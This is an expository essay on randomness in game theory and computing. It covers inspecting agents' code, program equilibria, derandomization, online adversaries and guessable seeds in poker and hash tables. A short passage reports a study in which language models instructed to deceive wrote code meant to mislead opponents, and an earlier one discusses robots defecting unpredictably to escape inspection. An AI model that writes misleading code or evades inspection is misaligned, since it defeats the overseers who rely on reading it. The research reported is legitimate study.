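Now suppose Alice can pay 2 to learn the draw. If Bob always sent a cooperative robot, she would save the 2 and trust blindly, and Bob would then be tempted to send a thief. In equilibrium, both randomize. If the robot defects with probability d, blind trust earns Alice 20(1 − d) − 100d = 20 − 120d. Inspecting earns her 20(1 − d) − 2 = 18 − 20d, because she walks out on a robot that is about to defect. The two are equal at d = 0.02. A cooperative robot earns Bob 20 whether or not Alice inspects, while a thief earns him 100 only when she doesn't, so these are equal when she trusts blindly one time in five. The robot therefore defects 2%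 of the time and Alice inspects 80% of the time. On average, she gets 17.6 and Bob gets 20.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove that cheap inspection of this kind creates an equilibrium better for both sides in almost every game where both would gain if Bob could commit to a fixed action. They also point out that Alice doesn't inspect more often when inspection gets cheaper. If the cost falls from 2 to 1, the robot defects 1% of the time instead of 2%, but Alice still inspects 80% of the time, because her rate only has to make Bob indifferent between his options. The bad equilibrium also remains, because if Alice expects the robot to defect at least 90% of the time, an inspection isn't worth 2 and she walks out.

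All this assumes that the robot can't tell a test from the real transaction, or can't act on the difference.

### Trust when Alice sees only the odds

Suppose instead that the robot has a source of noise that Alice can't reproduce. If Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates, he can safely replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice will still trust it after inspecting it. Trusting a robot that cooperates with probability c is worth

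20c − 100(1 − c) = 120c − 100

to Alice, which covers the cost of the inspection as long as c is at least 0.85. But by the time she decides, she has already paid the 2 and can't get it back. She will therefore trust any robot for which 120c − 100 is not negative, and Bob can go down to c = 5/6, or about 83.3%. At that point he averages 33.3 whenever she trusts the robot, compared with 20 for one that always cooperates.

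Alice now gains nothing by trusting Bob after an inspection, so she always loses 2 by inspecting. She therefore stops inspecting, and Bob then has no reason to hold back from outright theft, so Alice walks out. The only equilibrium is the original one, where both get nothing.

Bob could have earned 20 when Alice could see his random draw, but he loses that when the draw is hidden. He would do better with a robot that used no random numbers, or only ones that Alice could reproduce, provided she could check that it had no other source of randomness. He would also do better if inspection were free. He could then commit, like the leader in a Stackelberg game, to cooperating just over five sixths of the time, which would leave Alice a tiny profit.

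### Partial trust

Alice does better in a variant of the game where she can trust the robot partially, as well as trusting it fully or walking out. For example, she could register her business in a place with higher taxes and safer banks. She and Bob then each get 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25.

Partial trust is worth 10c − 25(1 − c) = 35c − 25 to Alice. Full trust is worth 120c − 100, which is at least as much only if c is at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. At that rate, Bob averages 29.4 if Alice trusts the robot fully. If he lowers c any further, she switches to partial trust and he gets at most 14.3, so he stops there. Alice then averages 5.9 before the cost of inspecting.

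In equilibrium, Bob still sometimes sends a robot that always defects. With an inspection cost of 2, he sends it 8% of the time and the 88% robot the other 92%. Alice inspects 31% of the time, and then fully trusts the 88% robot or walks out on the one that always defects. Otherwise she trusts partially without inspecting. She averages 3.4 and Bob averages 17.2. The share of robots that always defect is proportional to the inspection cost, so lowering that cost makes Bob send them less often.

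This works only because the robot can't tell how far Alice trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) prove that seeing the odds never creates an equilibrium better for both sides if the robot observes Alice's move before it acts. Bob could then make it treat her badly whenever she chose a cautious option, leaving her no good alternative to the move he wanted.

They also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether seeing the odds adds an equilibrium that both sides prefer. A simple general test for whether inspection helps is therefore unlikely to exist, so a designer has to look for particular types of game where the answer is known, such as those with partial trust.

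### Passwords

Letting Alice see the draw can also be worse than letting her see only the odds. For example, Bob might have to keep his profits from a successful deal in a password-protected account. If Alice can predict the robot's random numbers, she can predict the password and take the money, so Bob refuses to deal with her. A randomly generated password is safe if she can see only the odds.

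Kovařík and colleagues add this account to the partial-trust game. Both players can then gain if Alice sees the odds, but if she sees the draw, Bob stays out. That leaves both worse off than in the original outcome, where Alice walks out.

The same generator can therefore keep a thief out of Bob's account and let Bob's robot steal from Alice one time in six, at times she can't predict. Whether Bob should hide his random numbers depends on what the robot uses them for. The robot could draw the password from a private source and base its decision about whether to cooperate on numbers that Alice can reproduce.

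### Programs that run each other

So far, only Alice has been able to inspect the other player. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. A Nash equilibrium of this game is called a *program equilibrium*, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026) uses a version in which each player either takes $1 (defects) or gives the other player $3 (cooperates). Taking is better whatever the other player does, so both take and end up with $1, although each would have $3 if both gave.

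Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the opponent is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching programs. But a single extra space in one copy makes both defect, and two people who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce identical text.

A more robust approach relies on proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs such as DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough. Their code makes it possible to prove that if a proof of their cooperation exists, they will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove "if P is provable, then P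 is true" can also prove P. A proof of their cooperation therefore exists, and both copies find it.

Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs with only partial information about their opponents. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and simulated evolution also led to more cooperation.

Agents that decide by proving facts about each other don't need randomness, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. Running the network is much easier. However, if two programs each simulate the other in order to copy what it does, neither ever halts, because each simulation starts another.

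Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs this with a random choice:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent's program playing against this one, and copy its action.

When two of these programs play each other, both always cooperate. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation of its own, and every program above it in the chain copies that action. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 when ε is 0.01. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

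Bob's trick of defecting occasionally doesn't pay here. An opponent that cooperates with probability q against this program earns

(1 − q) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)q)

on average, which is 1.03 + 1.97q when ε is 0.01. It does best by always cooperating. The program never needs to learn q, because one simulation with fresh random numbers shows a defection exactly as often as the opponent would really defect. Alice trusted the robot fully until its odds fell below a threshold, whereas this program cooperates less as soon as its opponent does.

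Oesterheld's program also cooperates with some proof-based opponents. One of these searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. It can easily find one, since Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld on AXRP, objected that long chains of simulations waste computing time. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a clever compiler could recognize the pattern and draw the chain's length at random without running the chain. Filan also objected that the program cooperates even with an opponent that always cooperates, when defecting would earn $4 instead of $3. Oesterheld replies that the opponent's author might have chosen it at random from a series of programs, where the first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that exploited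 the first would then lose the cooperation of the second.

### Shared random numbers

With three players, a program that simulates both opponents starts almost two new simulations on average, and each of those starts almost two more, so the process may never end. The program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but a defection in that simulation wouldn't show whether the opponent was defecting unprovoked or punishing the third player.

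Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the entries before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on copies of the list with one or more of these entries removed from the front. The simulated programs get a lower count, so the simulations can't nest more deeply than the original count.

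In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game in which none of them can determine whether the current round is the last. Many of the simulations are duplicates. If the programs did not store and reuse the results, they would still halt, but their average running time would be infinite for small ε.

Programs like these can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to. If the programs have only private random numbers, some of these outcomes are no longer stable. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, but one pirate who hires a lawyer alone can't stop a defector.

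The first pirate submits a program that uses a private random number to defect three quarters of the time. The other two programs simulate it with their own random numbers, so each simulation produces a defection three quarters of the time, independently of the other. If each program hires a lawyer when its simulation produces a defection, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, the first pirate averages 10.66. The first pirate gains by cheating in both cases, since both averages are above 10.

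If the pirates' programs share their random numbers, the two honest ones always see the same thing and can punish together. They can also detect whether a simulated program has read any private random numbers and treat that as cheating. This check would also work for Bob's robot. Alice could apply it only to the code that decides whether to cooperate, and not to the password generator.

Private random numbers are enough if punishments don't have to be coordinated. Cooper and colleagues prove this for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action.

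### Language models that read each other's code

Programs used to be bad at interpreting an opponent's code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which each entry received its opponent's source code. The top three entries ignored the code and played randomly.

Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed 12 models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

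The models were significantly less accurate on programs that used randomness. Some of this may be unavoidable, because the researchers found the correct answers by running the programs. A program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round has about a 60% chance of cooperating for ten rounds in a row. A model that interprets the code perfectly can calculate those odds but can't determine whether the program defected in a particular run.

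Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each copy rewrote its program after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some copies were told to cooperate honestly, some to deceive where it helped and some to maximize their score. Only the copies told to deceive often wrote code designed to mislead a reader, and they earned little more than their opponents. Most copies soon stopped writing programs that analysed the opponent's code during play. They adapted to it between rounds instead, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat.

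Glass replaced the code with prose. Nine short documents each described when to share a sum of money equally with another player and when to keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair of documents and decided what the first player would do. "Mirror", which shares only with players who would share with it, scored highest at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping the money scored 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each made the same decision as Opus in at least 78 of the 81 cases. The ranking could change with other competitors, because for any strategy someone could write another that specifically punishes it.

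When two Mirror players meet, their rule is equally consistent with both sharing and both taking. Oesterheld's program settles such cases by having a small chance of cooperating outright. Mirror has no such step, so Claude, as the judge, had to choose an outcome, and it chose sharing. Glass notes that this outcome comes from the judge, not the strategy. Nothing in Mirror's rule would prevent another judge from choosing taking.

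## Replacing random bits with computation

Many programs use random numbers although nobody is trying to predict or copy them. For example, Aaronson's random search for the 1s in a million-bit string needs about four looks, while a deterministic search can need 250,001. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, ask whether a deterministic program could always replace a random one with a tolerable amount of extra work. They call this replacement *derandomization*, and they would easily accept 250,001 looks as tolerable.

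### P and BPP

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some deterministic program solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. *BPP* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time using random bits, as long as it answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The 2/3 threshold is arbitrary, because running the program 101 times and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of error from 1/3 to less than one in a thousand, and further runs shrink it exponentially.

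Every problem in P is also in BPP, because a program doesn't have to use random bits. If P = BPP, random bits never turn an impractical yes-or-no problem into a practical one, at least by the generous standard that counts any polynomial-time algorithm as practical.

Some randomized methods are easy to replace. Suppose a host must seat four guests, A, B, C and D, at two tables. Every pair except A and D has quarrelled, and the host wants to separate as many of the five quarrelling pairs as possible. (Computer scientists would call the guests the vertices of a graph, the quarrels its edges, and the seating a cut.) Tossing a coin for each guest separates each pair half the time, or 2.5 quarrelling pairs on average. Some seating must therefore separate at least three. The *method of conditional expectations* finds one by seating the guests in turn, and each time working out the average result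 if coins decided all the remaining seats:

1. A goes to table 1. The average is still 2.5.
2. B at table 1 would lower the average to 2. B at table 2 is certainly apart from A, and the other four quarrels each have an even chance, so the average is 3. B goes to table 2.
3. C has quarrelled with both A and B and will be apart from exactly one of them. The average is 3 either way, and C goes to table 1.
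4. D has quarrelled with B and C, who are now at different tables, so the total is 3 wherever D sits.

At each step the current average lies halfway between the averages for the two tables, so choosing the better table never lowers it. The final seating separates at least as many pairs as coin flips would on average, but it may not be the best possible. If C had gone to table 2, D could have joined A and the host would have separated four pairs.

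This method works only when the program can calculate the averages. Another approach is to use fewer coins and try every outcome. For example, A always sits at table 1, one coin seats B, another seats C, and D goes to table 2 only if the two coins differ. Any two guests still end up apart half the time. The four possible outcomes separate 0, 3, 3 and 4 quarrelling pairs, so the host can check them all and pick the one that separates 4. A thousand guests would need only ten coins, so the host would check 1,024 seatings instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

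### Hard problems as a source of pseudorandom bits

The ten coins are a seed, and the seating rule is a simple pseudorandom generator. It is good enough for this host, who cares only about pairs. Derandomizing all of BPP requires a generator that works for every polynomial-time program. If a seed of C log₂ n bits can replace the n random bits a program uses, there are only nᶜ seeds, and a deterministic program can run the original on every seed and take the majority answer. With n = 1,000 and C = 2, that takes about a million runs.

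Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson showed how to build such generators from a function that is hard to compute. The generator applies the function to many subsets of the seed's bits, any two of which have few bits in common, and each application yields one output bit. If a program behaved noticeably differently on these bits than on truly random ones, it could be used to predict one of the bits from the bits before it. The predictor could then serve as part of a small circuit that computes the hard function, which contradicts the assumption that no small circuit does.

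Nisan and Wigderson needed a function that is hard on most inputs, but Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson later showed that a function hard on some inputs is enough. As Budinich and Fortnow (2018) state the result in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, generators with such short seeds exist if and only if some problem that takes time 2^O(l) on inputs of l bits has no circuits smaller than 2^(εl), for some ε above zero. This means the problem must stay exponentially hard even for someone who can design a separate circuit for each input length. If such a problem exists, then P = BPP.

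These generators can take longer to run than the programs they have to fool. This is acceptable when a program is only solving a problem for its user, with no opponent involved, but it would make the generators useless for hiding anything from a determined opponent.

Most complexity theorists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow listed it with the unique games conjecture and the strong exponential-time hypothesis as strong assumptions that nobody could be completely confident of, though he thought a refutation of any of them was unlikely in the near future. In October 2026, OpenAI proved the unique games conjecture and refuted the strong exponential-time hypothesis. Fortnow describes the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It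 also refuted a weaker hypothesis about 3-SAT, the problem of whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. For large formulas, the new algorithm is faster than 2^(cn) for every c above zero, where n is the number of variables, so 3-SAT can't be the hard problem that Impagliazzo and Wigderson need. Their assumption survives because any other exponential-time problem would do, but the refutation of a similar assumption is a reason to be less confident in it.

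### What researchers have derandomized

P = BPP is still unproved. It is not among the titles in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results that OpenAI released in October, but a similar theorem about memory is. Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI fully derandomized logarithmic space. If a randomized program solves a yes-or-no problem in polynomial time with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, some deterministic program also solves it with memory of that order. OpenAI later added a proof in Lean, a language for checking proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). The theorem doesn't conflict with the one-bit learner that needed a coin to tell two other coins apart, because the theorem's programs can reread their input any number of times, while the learner sees each toss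 once.

Deterministic methods have also matched the speed of randomized ones in cases where a polynomial slowdown would matter. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a deterministic method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, in time proportional to the network's size. For decades, only a randomized method had been this fast. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published the deterministic method in November 2026 and credited its main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra.

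The best-known problem with a fast randomized solution and no known fast deterministic one is *polynomial identity testing*. The task is to decide whether an algebraic expression is zero for all values of its variables. For example, (x + y)(x − y) − x² + y² is always zero. Multiplying out the brackets gives the answer, but a product of 100 brackets with two terms each expands to 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Substituting random numbers and checking whether the result is zero is far quicker. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a non-zero polynomial of degree d gives zero with probability at most d/N if each number is chosen at random from N values. For degree 100 and values from 1 to 10,000, one trial misses a non-zero polynomial at most 1% of the time, and five independent trials all miss it at most once in ten billion.

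Some special cases no longer need randomness. Suppose n men and n women have each said whom they would be willing to date, and a matchmaker wants to know whether everyone can have a willing partner. The matchmaker can make an n-by-n table with a separate variable for each willing pair and zeros elsewhere. The table's determinant is identically zero exactly when no complete pairing exists, so substituting random numbers for the variables gives a quick test that many processors can share. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reports that five researchers found a deterministic parallel method in June 2026, solving a problem that had been open since the 1980s. With polynomially many processors, the method runs in time polynomial in log n.

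### What VP ≠ VNP changes

A theorem about a different quantity, the *permanent*, advanced the general problem in November 2026. A table with rows a, b and c, d has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc, and larger permanents also have only plus signs. Determinants are easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that permanents are hard to compute using only additions and multiplications. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved this conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, on November 23. Anthropic's bound says that the permanent of an n-by-n table needs circuits of size at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Aaronson reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but far more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses.

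More than two decades earlier, Kabanets and Impagliazzo had shown how to use such a bound in *Derandomizing Polynomial Identity Tests means proving circuit lower bounds*. If circuits for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial, a deterministic program can test in subexponential time whether an arithmetic formula is identically zero. (A formula differs from a circuit in that it can't reuse intermediate results.) In a method similar to Nisan and Wigderson's, the program evaluates permanents on overlapping selections from a short list of numbers and uses the results in place of random inputs to the formula. If a non-zero formula came out as zero every time, one could use it to build a small circuit for the permanent, contradicting the assumption.

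The proof of VP ≠ VNP means that this deterministic test no longer depends on an unproved assumption. *Derandomize PIT one class up*, an entry in an online list of open problems, reports that in August 2026 the subexponential record covered circuits of constant depth. This test extends that to formulas of any depth. But subexponential time can still be much longer than polynomial time, and a faster test by this route would need a stronger bound on the permanent.

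Kabanets and Impagliazzo also proved a result in the other direction. A polynomial-time deterministic test for circuits would imply either that permanents are hard in Valiant's sense or that some problems in NEXP, a very large class, have no polynomial-size Boolean circuits. The test therefore looked very hard to find, because finding it would also prove a famous lower bound. Since the bound for permanents is now a theorem, finding the test would no longer imply anything new by this argument. This removes one reason to expect the search to fail, but it doesn't provide an algorithm.

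The theorem doesn't prove P = BPP either. Impagliazzo and Wigderson's result requires a problem that is hard for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits, and according to *Computational Complexity*, algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones.

### Opponents who choose the input

Even if P = BPP, a footballer taking penalties would still need to randomize. A BPP program receives its whole input before it tosses a coin, and the input doesn't change in response, but an opponent can supply the input piece by piece and react to what the program has done so far.

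Computer scientists study this in *online problems*, where a program must deal with each request before it sees the next. They measure a program by its *competitive ratio*, the most its cost can be as a multiple of the lowest cost possible for someone who knew all the requests in advance. For a randomized program they use its average cost. Shai Ben-David, Allan Borodin, Richard Karp, Gábor Tardos and Avi Wigderson ranked the possible opponents in the 1990s:

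- An oblivious opponent fixes every request in advance. In the words of Akbari, Coiteux-Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Online Locality Meets Distributed Quantum Computing*, it does so "before the algorithm starts to flip coins".
- An adaptive online opponent sees the program's earlier draws before it chooses each request, but its own cost, which serves as the benchmark, comes from handling each request as it arrives.
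- An adaptive offline opponent chooses its requests in the same way, but can wait until the end, when it knows all the draws, to work out the cheapest way of handling them.

"On the Power of Randomization in On-Line Algorithms" proves that randomizing gains nothing against an adaptive offline opponent, because if a randomized program achieves some competitive ratio against it, so does a deterministic one. Such an opponent sees each move before it replies, so any strategy for replying that beats every deterministic program also beats a randomized one. The gain is also limited against an adaptive online opponent. If one randomized program achieves a ratio of c against that opponent and another achieves d against an oblivious opponent, some deterministic program achieves a ratio of c × d.

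Paging shows how much depends on the opponent. Suppose a computer's fast memory, or cache, holds 100 of a program's 101 pages of data. Whenever the program requests the page that isn't there, the computer must fetch it and evict another to make room. If the eviction rule is deterministic, an opponent who knows it can always request the missing page, so every request requires a fetch. Someone who knew all the requests in advance would evict the page whose next request was furthest away, and would need at most one fetch per 100 requests. An opponent can therefore force any deterministic rule to make at least 100 times as many fetches as necessary.

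A randomized rule called *marking* does much better against an oblivious opponent. It marks each page when a request for it arrives, and evicts a random unmarked page when it needs room. Once all 100 pages in the cache are marked and a request arrives for another, it clears the marks and starts a new phase. With 101 pages, the first request of a phase always costs 1. After that, the missing page is equally likely to be any of the 100 unmarked ones, so the next request for an unmarked page costs 1 with probability 1/100, the one after that with probability 1/99, and so on down to 1/2. The expected cost of a phase is

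1 + 1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 ≈ 5.2,

while someone who knew the future would pay 1. With more pages in play, marking can do somewhat worse, but its ratio never exceeds about 10.4. An adaptive opponent who sees which page the rule has evicted can simply request it, and the ratio is 100 again.

No randomized rule can guarantee a ratio below 5.2 for a cache of this size. *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future* (Mikkelsen, 2015) found that the same limit applies to programs that receive a little information about the future. To beat the limit, a paging program needs a number of advice bits proportional to the number of requests. To match it, the program needs a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests, because an adviser who knows the requests can name a good seed from a short list. The program can then run without random bits. Mikkelsen proved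 that random bits and a small amount of foresight are equally powerful in paging and several related problems, so foresight, as well as computation, can replace randomness.

The gain from randomizing can also be slight. *Randomization Helps in Online Graph Exploration* (Baligács, Hazła and Volk, 2026) considers an agent that must visit every stop on a ring of roads and return to its start, but learns a road's length only when it reaches one end. If one road is longer than all the others together, the best tour avoids it and travels the rest twice. Otherwise, the best tour goes around the ring once. When the agent first meets a long road, it can't tell which case it is in.

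Suppose the agent is 10 km from its start, the road ahead is 25 km long, and going back to the next stop on the other side would take 15 km. The paper's deterministic rule goes ahead only if the road is no longer than about 22 km, so the agent turns back. The randomized rule goes ahead half the time in this case, and less often for longer roads. Its ratio is at most 1.315, compared with 1.366 for the best deterministic rule. This is the first proof that randomizing helps in this kind of exploration, and the guarantee holds even if the opponent can adapt the ring to the agent's draws in a limited way. No randomized rule can achieve a ratio below about 1.116, so there may be a better rule than this one.

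### How many random bits a long game needs

An opponent in a repeated game sees the agent's earlier moves and can use them to work out the agent's seed. Budinich and Fortnow calculated how much the opponent can gain this way in matching pennies, where the winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1. Equilibrium play over n rounds uses one random bit per round. If the agent has only (1 − γ)n bits, an opponent with enough computing power can win an average of at least γ per round.

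The opponent lists every possible seed and the moves it would produce. In each round it goes with the majority of the seeds that fit the agent's moves so far, and then crosses out those that the latest move has contradicted. Suppose a fraction p of the remaining seeds agree on the next move, where p is at least one half. The opponent's expected gain is 2p − 1, and the move reveals on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

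bits about the seed. If the seeds divide evenly, the opponent gains nothing but learns a full bit. If they all agree, it gains 1 and learns nothing. With p = 3/4, it gains 0.5 and learns 0.81 bits. The gain and the information always add up to at least 1.

Over 100 rounds, the agent's loss and the number of bits it reveals therefore add up to at least 100. An agent with an 80-bit seed can reveal only 80 bits, so it loses at least 20. It can keep the loss to 20 by playing at random for 80 rounds and repeating one move for the other 20. An agent with a 32-bit seed would lose at least 968 over 1,000 rounds.

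### Short seeds and one-way functions

The opponent in this argument may need an enormous amount of computation. An 80-bit seed has about 10²⁴ possible values, and no known method can take the majority vote over them efficiently in general. If both players are limited to polynomial time, Budinich and Fortnow show that the agent can manage with a much shorter seed, provided *one-way functions* exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse for nearly all random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since nobody knows how to recover the primes from their product quickly on an ordinary computer.

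If one-way functions exist, an agent in a long enough game of n rounds can stretch n^δ random bits into n pseudorandom bits, for any δ above zero. With δ = 1/2, a million rounds would take a thousand random bits. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that bits look random to every polynomial-time test exactly when no polynomial-time program can predict the next one noticeably better than chance. An opponent limited to polynomial time therefore gains almost nothing by trying to predict the agent's bits, so the two players are very close to equilibrium.

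If one-way functions don't exist, the opponent can reverse any procedure that is easy to compute, including the one that turns the seed into moves. The opponent can then find seeds that fit the moves so far and predict the next move. The short seed therefore suffices if and only if one-way functions exist.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. There is some reason to be cautious about particular candidates, since Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects that some of the algorithms AI is now discovering will break cryptosystems in use. Breaking one system would expose every agent whose generator relied on it, though it wouldn't show that one-way functions don't exist.

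An agent with more computing time than its opponent can use an even shorter seed. Budinich and Fortnow show, under an assumption like Impagliazzo and Wigderson's, that a number of random bits proportional to log n is enough if the opponent is limited to time nᵏ for some fixed k and the agent can use a larger polynomial. A seed this short has only polynomially many possible values, so the agent is protected only while the opponent lacks the time to try them all.

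*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) extends the results to every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires mixing. If players have unlimited computing power, the number of random bits they need grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If one-way functions don't exist, the same is true for polynomial-time players, because an efficient opponent can exploit anyone who uses fewer. The paper leaves open how much such an opponent can win.

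In some other games, a fixed number of random bits is enough however long the game lasts. This holds when, for each player, the single-round game has an equilibrium that gives that player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The players can then follow an agreed sequence of moves for most of the game and play these equilibria in the last few rounds. Anyone who departs from the sequence loses that reward. As long as nobody does, only the final rounds need random draws, because the players have no reason to exploit each other's predictable moves before then.

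### Few strategies instead of few bits

An agent can also save random bits by mixing over fewer strategies. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2003 that in a two-player game with N actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, players can come within ε of equilibrium by each choosing with equal odds from a list of about 12 ln N / ε² actions, with repeats allowed. Such lists exist because a random sample of actions from an equilibrium mixture will probably have an average payoff close to the mixture's against any one reply, and a sample of this size is large enough for that to hold against all N replies at once.

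This is consistent with the result for matching pennies, because a short list protects the agent only if the opponent can't narrow it down during play. If each player writes down all 100 moves before the game begins, the opponent is oblivious and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. With ε = 0.1, a list of about 83,000 sequences is enough, and picking one takes only 17 random bits. An opponent who can react to each move has 2^(2¹⁰⁰ − 1) strategies. For that many, the formula gives a list so long that choosing from it takes about 110 bits, more than the 100 coin tosses it was meant to replace.

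### When tossing the coin has a price

The results so far limit the agent's supply of random bits but don't reduce its payoff for using them. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass instead made each player's payoff depend on the computation it uses. According to Hubáček and colleagues, Halpern and Pass found that rock-paper-scissors may have no Nash equilibrium if randomizing lowers a player's payoff, but that their games always have one if randomizing carries no penalty.

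The proof against randomizing shows that some fixed move is always at least as good as a mixture. A fixed move also avoids the fee, so neither player would randomize in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them would do better by switching, so the game has no exact equilibrium. This matters little in practice when the fee is small, because if both players choose with equal odds, neither can gain more than the fee by changing, which makes the situation nearly an equilibrium. However, an agent that reduces its own resource use will drop the coin toss first, since the toss never seems worth the fee against an opponent who chooses with equal odds.

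### An opponent with the seed

A host can derandomize a seating plan without losing anything if a guest works out the result, but a player in a zero-sum game can lose every round if its opponent can work out its moves, as Bob's robot did when Alice's test reproduced its random numbers. One-way functions don't protect an agent whose opponent has the seed, because the opponent can rerun the agent's program with no more computing power than the agent uses.

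If the opponent has a copy of the agent, the agent can't make itself less predictable by computing more, because the copy performs the same computation. But if the agent draws a new seed of a few hundred random bits from a physical source that the opponent can't observe, the opponent can no longer use the old copy to predict its moves. A generator based on a sound one-way function can then expand that seed into enough pseudorandom bits for a very long game.

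## How opponents profit from random behaviour

Randomness let Bob's robot steal from Alice at times she couldn't predict, but it can also help an agent's opponents. Many programs have used seeds that an outsider could guess. Even perfect random bits don't protect an agent if its answers reveal them, or if an opponent can keep trying until a draw goes badly for the agent.

### Seeds that an opponent can guess

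Arkin, Hill and colleagues worked out every player's cards in an online poker game while the hand was in progress (*How we Learned to Cheat in Online Poker*, Datamation, September 1999). The software's makers had published their shuffling method to show that the game was fair. A deck has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, but the program started each shuffle from a 32-bit seed, which allows only about 4 billion. It took the seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which left 86.4 million possibilities. By synchronizing their clock with the server's, Arkin and colleagues reduced this to about 200,000.

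After the first round of betting, a player can see five cards, two in hand and three on the table. Five cards can be dealt in about 312 million ways, so the chance that even one wrong seed would also match them is less than one in a thousand. The program that searched the seeds therefore identified the whole deck.

The shuffle also had a lesser flaw, because it swapped each card in turn with one from a random position anywhere in the deck. With three cards, this gives 27 equally likely sequences of swaps but only six possible orders. Since 27 is not a multiple of 6, some orders must be more likely than others. A player who knew these odds could have gained a small edge over many hands, though far less than by using the seed to work out the exact cards.

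A program that uses no seed can be just as vulnerable. A hash table uses a hash function to assign each item to one of many buckets, so the program only has to search one bucket to find it. If an opponent sends n items that all land in the same bucket, the program has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones, which takes about n²/2 comparisons. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) prepared about 90,000 short strings that collided in Perl's hash table. Perl took almost two hours to store them, compared with less than two seconds for similar strings that didn't collide. Crosby and Wallach also overloaded Bro, a network intrusion detector, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, until it was missing up to 71% of the traffic.

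Crosby and Wallach recommended *universal hashing*, in which the program draws a secret key at start-up and uses it to pick a hash function from a large family. Any two items then have only a small chance of colliding, so an opponent can't prepare collisions in advance. But like the marking rule in paging, this gives a guarantee only against an oblivious opponent. In *SipHash*, Aumasson and Bernstein (2012) pointed out that a lookup takes slightly longer when items collide, so an opponent can detect collisions by timing the server. With the simple functions that Crosby and Wallach had suggested, the opponent can use a few detected collisions to predict many more. Python's developers had just added a secret key to their own hash function, and Aumasson and Bernstein recovered that key from two outputs.

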